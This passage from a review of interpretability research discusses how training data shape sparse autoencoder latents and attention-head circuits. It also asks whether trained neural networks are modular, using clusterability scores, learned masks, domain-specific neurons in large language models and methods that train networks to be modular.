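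The amount of training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of activations used in training and found that SAEs could reconstruct activations well with much less data than researchers now commonly use, but needed more before separate training runs reliably produced matching latents. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an SAE was trained on enough text to settle which latents it will learn.

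Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared between random seeds, even though the training text was identical. To show that a change of text matters, researchers therefore have to compare its effect with the variation between seeds, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues compared different bands with repeated samples from one band. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training SAEs without an external dataset. That would remove one arbitrary choice, but the latents would still depend on the random seed and the training settings.

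### Watching parts form

To study how a network's own training data shape its parts, researchers can follow the parts as they develop. One line of work uses the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which measures how precisely training has to fix the weights. It considers all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and asks how fast the volume of this region shrinks as ε is halved:

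λ = −log₂ (volume at ε/2 ÷ volume at ε), as ε approaches zero

Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can take any value, and the region is a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides the width by √2, so λ is ½.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies this measure to one attention head at a time, and to chosen kinds of text. The heads of a small transformer had similar values early in training, which then diverged according to the type of head. One induction head appeared to be partly specialised for code. If so, a researcher who tested it only on English prose would miss part of its role.

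Specialisation also requires enough data. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies BERT models, in which some heads come to attend along grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its object. It reports that distinct specialised heads emerge at a threshold number of training examples, where the relationship between error and the amount of data changes abruptly.

### Grouping heads by their response to data

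In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) group components by what they call *susceptibility*, which is how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of some pattern. They estimate it without retraining the model, by making small random changes to the component's weights and comparing the effects on the loss for one token with the effects on the overall loss.

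For example, suppose three small changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If they also raise the loss on "Potter" after a repeated "Harry" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two losses rise together, and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues then say that the head *expresses* this continuation, meaning that it helps to predict it. If the loss on "Potter" falls as the overall loss rises, the susceptibility is positive and the head *suppresses* the continuation. In symbols, the susceptibility is

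χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

where the first term counts only changes to the head's own weights.

They calculated this for all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks, using many tokens from different kinds of text. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, separated the induction heads from heads that predict common word sequences. The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, while the second pattern, which distinguished the induction circuit, accounted for 1.8% and 0.4%. The grouping therefore relies on small differences between heads that mostly responded to data in the same way.

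Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effect of ablating a head on the loss for each token. They therefore add information that ablation doesn't provide, but two heads could be grouped together by their susceptibilities and not by ablation. Baker and colleagues chose attention heads as the components beforehand, so the method shows which heads to group but not whether heads are the right units.

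The same measurements can group tokens instead of heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, of which 50.8% matched SAE features. Those features came from a different model, Pythia-70m, so the match suggests that both methods pick up regularities in the text as well as details of one network. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that such groupings developed in very similar ways during training from different random starts.

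### Changing the training data

The most direct evidence that data shape a model's parts comes from changing the data and retraining. Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning* with the same 3-million-parameter design. They used susceptibilities to identify tokens associated with the induction circuit, many of them in repeated sequences, and changed these tokens' weight in the training loss. They trained four models at each of four weightings.

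Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the tokens had zero weight, and formed sooner when the tokens had two or four times the normal weight. Models trained with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with four times that weight often had three. Even the number of heads in a circuit can therefore depend on how much the training data reward its behaviour. It is unsurprising that a model does not learn to continue repeated sequences when training does not reward this. The other experiment is more informative because the added data did not directly reward either of the mechanisms being compared.

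In that experiment, transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as ")(". A model could classify all the training data correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. Wang and Murfet used the omitted strings to tell which rule a model had learned, since only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

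They then added strings that both rules reject. One kind was a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, as in "(())))". Another had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones over more of its length. They trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
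| Original | 31.0% |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| With more almost-equal strings | 49.7% |

All 100 models learned to count when trained with the almost-nested strings, while more models learned to check nesting when trained with the almost-equal strings. The extra data changed which algorithm the models tended to learn, although both algorithms gave the right answer on every training example.

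Wang and Murfet had predicted these shifts from the local learning coefficient, λ. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable under Bayesian theory, by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised λ for models that check nesting and hardly changed it for models that count.

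The almost-equal strings were expected to raise λ for models that count. Instead, they lowered it for both kinds of model, and by more for models that check nesting. The prediction came true, but for a different reason than expected. The theory also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which is still a hypothesis.

### Defining parts over the whole training distribution

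Since training data shape the parts, one could require researchers to define parts over all the training data, or a representative sample, instead of a few prompts. This would remove much of the freedom to choose a convenient dataset. It would also reveal when a component has other roles, such as an induction head that is partly specialised for code. And it would tie parts to what training rewarded, excluding connections that matter only on artificial prompts.

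However, the proposal would not make the circuit unique. In the copying experiment, the control prompts used words in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and the circuits found on them did not differ significantly from those for single bands. The proposal is also hard to carry out. Bayat Makou and colleagues could create this control only because Pythia's training text is public.

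Averaging over all the data also hides parts that rarely matter. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.000005, which is below any practical threshold. If the mechanism makes the model follow a rare but dangerous instruction, a safety researcher would want to find it, and would do better with a dataset chosen for that purpose.

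The training data also cannot separate things that always occur together. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The two rules for parentheses give the same answers on all the training data, so a model's answers reveal which rule it uses only when it is tested on the omitted strings. A definition based only on outputs over the training distribution would treat the two mechanisms as one.

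Susceptibilities are a compromise, because they measure how a part responds to small shifts away from the training distribution. Researchers can use them to compare parts over many kinds of text without giving each kind equal weight. But the method assumes that responses are proportional to the size of the shift, and the unexpected effect of the almost-equal strings may mean that this assumption fails for larger shifts. Researchers who want to know how a part behaves on unusual inputs still have to test it on those inputs.

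## Are trained networks modular?

Every method for dividing up a network returns a division, even if the network has no natural parts, and parameter decomposition assumes a kind of modularity from the start. Whether trained networks are modular depends first on whether "modular" means structurally modular, with groups of tightly linked units, or functionally modular, with parts that each do one job. Ideally, a researcher can remove a functional module without harming the network's other abilities, and the network reuses the module wherever the same job comes up.

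The structural idea goes back to *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which describes *nearly decomposable* systems. Their subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly, and links within a subsystem are generally stronger than links between subsystems. *Chapter 8*, a set of university notes on the essay, illustrates why separable parts are useful with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each, and so 100¹⁰ combinations. If the dials are faulty and each clicks at its correct setting, a thief can solve them one at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 500 in all. A network that can improve one ability without disrupting the others would have a similar advantage in training.

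### Clusters in the weights

To measure structural modularity, researchers can treat a network's neurons as the nodes of a graph and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. They then look for groups with little weight crossing between them. The crossing weight alone would be a poor score, because cutting off a single weakly connected neuron would minimise it. The *normalised cut*, or n-cut, therefore divides by the total weight attached to each group:

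n-cut = Σ W(group, rest) / vol(group)

W is the total weight of the links that leave the group, and vol adds up the weights of all the links attached to each of its neurons. Suppose links of weight 1 connect neuron a to b and c to d, and a link of weight 0.1 connects b to c.

| Division | Calculation | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1 | 0.095 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 1/1 + 1/3.2 | 1.31 |
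| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 | 2 |

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link weight that leaves the group. This is about 5% for the natural division and 100% for the worst one.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) calculated the n-cut of image classifiers. A network can have a low n-cut just because it has a few large weights and many small ones, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer and calculated the score again. If training arranges the weights into clusters, the trained network should score lower than its shuffled copies.

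An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and pruning had removed 90% of their weights. The search divided each network into four groups of neurons.

| Training images | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat every shuffle | The same, with dropout |
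|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST (digits) | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Even on Fashion-MNIST, the effect was small. On average, 47% of a group's link weight left the group, compared with 50% after shuffling. The researchers called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

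Clusters seem to develop as a network learns, even when it only memorises its training data. Networks that failed to learn random labels for 60,000 images of noise were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. But all ten networks that memorised the labels of 3,000 such images were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies.

In 2021, Filan and colleagues tested six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs and found each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. They also trained small networks on pictures of two digits side by side. Relative to their shuffles, the networks were more clusterable when the task was to add the digits than when both halves showed the same digit. This fits the idea that independent computations produce clusters. But the result can depend on the number of groups the researcher chooses, and with two groups instead of four or more,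 none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks was significantly clusterable. These results are also old and concern image classifiers, and Filan and colleagues did not settle whether other kinds of network are clusterable.

### Similar causes and similar effects

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. It made the networks more clusterable, although one might expect it to spread each function over many neurons and make a network less modular. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) offer an explanation in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained small networks on MNIST, kept 249 that had learned the task, and grouped the neurons in each layer by similarity rather than by the weights between them.

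They chose the groups using a score developed by the physicist Mark Newman and colleagues. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines it as the share of links that fall within groups minus the share expected by chance. In the example with four neurons, 95% of the link weight falls within the natural groups and 50% would be expected there by chance, so the score is 0.45. Putting all four neurons in one group gives a score of 0.

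Dropout raised this score more than the other training settings, because the neurons in each group had become near-copies. When dropout turns one copy off, another can supply the same information. Lange and colleagues point out that this redundancy has little to do with what people usually mean by a module, and suggest that it may also explain dropout's effect on clusters in the weights.

They mainly compared two kinds of similarity between neurons. *Upstream* measures count two neurons as similar if they respond similarly to inputs. *Downstream* measures count them as similar if changing them has similar or connected effects on the network's output or loss. Suppose two neurons both respond to a loop in the lower half of a digit, but one raises the score for 6 and the other raises the score for 8. An upstream measure would count them as similar, but a downstream measure might not.

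Lange and colleagues grouped neurons using eight measures, four upstream and four downstream. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed on the groups, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common, and training reduced the difference only slightly. "Neurons with the same function" can therefore refer to two different sets of groups in the same layer, and neither has to match the clusters in the weights. Lange and colleagues cite Béna and Goodman (2021), who found that even extremely sparse links between modules do not guarantee that the modules have separate functions.

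### Finding functions with learned masks

A more direct test of functional modularity is to choose a function and look for the weights that carry it out. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. They trained the mask on examples of one function, with a penalty for every weight kept. The mask is binary because fractional values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes. Inverting the mask removes the function's weights and leaves the others.

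Csordás and colleagues say a modular network should *specialise*, using different weights for different functions, and *reuse* the same weights when the same function is needed again. In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, which is some evidence of specialisation.

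To test whether networks reuse mechanisms, they trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One addition mechanism would have been enough for both sums, but the networks learned a separate one for each. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights used for the first sum.

| Network | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
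| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 2% | 100% |

The LSTM could have done the sums one after the other with the same weights. When the researchers forced it to process the pairs one at a time, the result was nearly the same. Their explanation is that reuse requires a network to bring different inputs to one place in the same form, which is hard to learn when the same weights have to both route and transform information.

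This experiment shows how much the two senses of modularity can differ. If the two copies of addition shared no neurons, their n-cut would be 0 and the network would be as structurally modular as possible. Each copy would be a removable part with one function, but the network would have no reusable module for addition.

Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on the whole task, then trained masks on data that left out certain combinations. The remaining examples still contained all the rules, but the masked networks did much worse on the omitted combinations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from double addition, because pruning may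 have replaced a general method with a shortcut, as it did in the pronoun circuits.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for the intermediate steps of a task inside a network. An image classifier was given four pictures, each with two shapes. In three pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the task was to pick out the fourth. They trained a mask to isolate a subnetwork for "inside", using examples where contact did not matter, then tested it on two kinds of exception. If "inside" has its own subnetwork, that subnetwork should detect exceptions where one shape is outside the other, but miss exceptions where the shapes do not touch. With the subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should do the reverse.

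They ran such tests on two kinds of image classifier and on BERT-Small, a language model that had to detect grammatical agreement errors. Most results went in the predicted direction, but some were mixed. In one classifier, "contact" had a small, separable subnetwork, while the number of shapes seemed to depend on more widely spread weights. Three patterns of results did not differ significantly from those in networks with random weights. Starting from a pretrained model made the subnetworks more reliably modular in the language tasks but not in the vision tasks.

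These findings are compatible with the failure to reuse addition. Lepori and colleagues tested for specialisation, meaning whether two different steps have separate weights. They did not test whether a network that has to judge "inside" in two places uses one mechanism for both. Their method also requires researchers to name the steps in advance, so it could miss a network that solves the task using other steps.

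### Four domains in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test on language models so far in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

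Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

The average overlap between two tasks' neurons was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains. To test whether the neurons affected performance, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's neurons and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

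| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is strong evidence of specialisation, because the pattern held in all six models and with other ablation methods. But the domains are less separate than a comparison of the overlaps suggests, and are at best nearly decomposable. If each task has 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 230. The 3.0% overlap between domains is still about 60 times the 0.05% or so expected from two random sets of this size.

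The method may also make the models look more modular than they are. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two prompts in a pair. A neuron that is necessary for every task but has the same activation on both prompts scores zero and is left out of the comparison. For example, the tasks could share many neurons for reading English without increasing the measured overlap. Han and colleagues also scored only MLP neurons, not attention heads.

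The separation might also reflect vocabulary, since social tasks mention people and physical ones mention materials. As a control, Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, which can represent such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This control is not decisive, because GPT-2 is also much weaker in other ways, but direct controls for prompt similarity also suggested that vocabulary alone does not explain the separation.

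Earlier studies that Han and colleagues cite found less clear divisions. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) located neurons that mattered specifically for language, but had mixed results with reasoning. Hanna and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for grammar and word meaning were only partly separate from circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge. Their comparison puts all reasoning into one category, which could hide divisions within it.

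Whether a network looks modular also depends heavily on the size of the units. Earlier comparisons of circuits found that circuits for unrelated tasks can consist largely of the same MLP blocks but use different neurons inside them. The chosen number of modules matters too. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With ten groups, one was for programming. With 20, the programming group had split into narrower groups, including one for analysing and debugging code. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders raises the same difficulty.

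Some evidence of reuse seems to conflict with the double-addition result. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats, such as "132 − 129 =" and the same problem in words, draw on the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on whether functions had the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions were, which may explain the difference. Their two sums had separate inputs and outputs, whereas a language model receives every problem as tokens and applies the same weights at each position. Induction heads are another case of reuse in language models.

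### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that conventional training tends to produce the opposite of modularity. According to their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis, a trained network's representation of a concept is often fractured, meaning that the network has several disconnected mechanisms for it, each used in different contexts. The double addition is a clear example of fracture. Entanglement means that functions that should be independent interfere with one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

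Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose the pictures they liked and an algorithm varied the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The researchers trained the second, which has the same design, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture.

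Because the only input is a position, one can draw each neuron's activation as a picture to see what it contributes. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and features such as the eyes and mouth have distinct neurons. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns that mostly do not resemble a skull. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the picture in no recognisably meaningful way.

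The experiment shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation. It is weaker evidence of how common fracture is in language models. The networks differed in how they grew as well as in the training algorithm, and the trained one had to fit a single picture, with no reward for being able to vary it. Kumar and colleagues suspect the pursuit of one fixed objective and avoid blaming gradient descent itself. A language model must predict many kinds of text, so a mechanism that works in several contexts might save it from learning the same thing repeatedly.

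One of their language-model examples is GPT-3, from 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. They take this to show that it used different algorithms for the two sums, but a single mechanism for addition could also fail if it received the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the fracture may remain. If so, only internal tests can show whether a model is fractured. The shared neurons for arithmetic in different formats are evidence against a complete fracture in newer models.

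Some abilities may also have no compact part even if nothing is fractured. In Han and colleagues' experiment, removing the top neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%. The rest of the ability may be spread over many neurons, or different social tasks may have little in common. Kumar and colleagues warn that studying single neurons or small groups can distract from problems in how the whole network is organised. Lange and colleagues add that functions often need to share information. For instance, knowing what an object is helps to locate it, so strictly separating identification from location could make a network worse at both.

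### Modular along other axes, or on one input at a time

A defender of modularity can reply that researchers have looked for modules along the wrong axes. Suppose a linear layer has two channels, one that triples its input and one that passes its input on unchanged. No link crosses between the channels, so the n-cut is 0. If we describe the inputs and outputs along axes rotated by 45 degrees, each input has a link of weight 2 to one output and a link of weight 1 to the other. Grouping each input with the output it is most strongly linked to now gives an n-cut of 2/6 + 2/6, or about 0.67, although the layer still computes the same function.

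This reply is trivially true of a single linear layer, because singular value decomposition finds axes along which any weight matrix, even a random one, consists of separate channels. Such axes are evidence of modularity only if they also keep functions separate through several layers, including the nonlinear steps. Kumar and colleagues considered this reply for the trained skull network and looked at the activations along other axes. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, and still found disorder.

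Another reply is that a network may be modular on each input without dividing into fixed groups. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, for example, needed only a small share of its weight components for each token. Such sparse use does not imply clusters. Suppose a network has ten parts and uses two of them on each input, with every pair equally common. Each input needs only a fifth of the network, but dividing the parts into two groups of five would separate 25 of the 45 pairs. A network can therefore score low for clusters and still decompose into rarely used parts. Such a decomposition gives a short explanation of each output, but it does not by itself let researchers study one section of the network without thinking about the others, as clusters would.

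### Training for modularity

If ordinary training does not produce clear modules, developers can try to encourage them. Amer and Maul describe hypotheses from biology that modularity evolved because long or numerous connections put organisms at a disadvantage, or because organisms faced changing goals that shared subgoals. Pruning and weight-sparse training similarly favor networks with fewer connections.

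Filan and colleagues added a training penalty that directly discouraged networks from being hard to divide. They calculated it from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network's weights. These eigenvalues are small when a graph splits easily into groups. The table shows averages for ten small networks in each condition, trained on reduced MNIST images.

| Condition | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
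|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the shuffled copies scored even lower than the trained networks, so the penalty had evidently changed the sizes of the weights without arranging them into better groups. With pruning, the arrangement improved, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

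Another method needs less computation and builds clusters into the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, multiplied the initial weights between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 4.6, and then trained as usual. This made fully connected networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but it worked much less well in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Neither method rewards a cluster for having a single function.

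Developers can also build modules into the architecture. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Developers use this design mainly for efficiency, since the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. The experts are structurally separate from the start, but one expert may still do several jobs, and several experts may share a job. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) trained experts to specialise in ways modelled on the brain. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer.

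Built-in modules have drawbacks besides any loss of accuracy. Amer and Maul note that developers have to choose the number and size of the modules, how to connect them, and how to combine conflicting outputs. Developers also have to divide the problem into meaningful subproblems beforehand, which is difficult because people usually use neural networks for problems they do not understand well.
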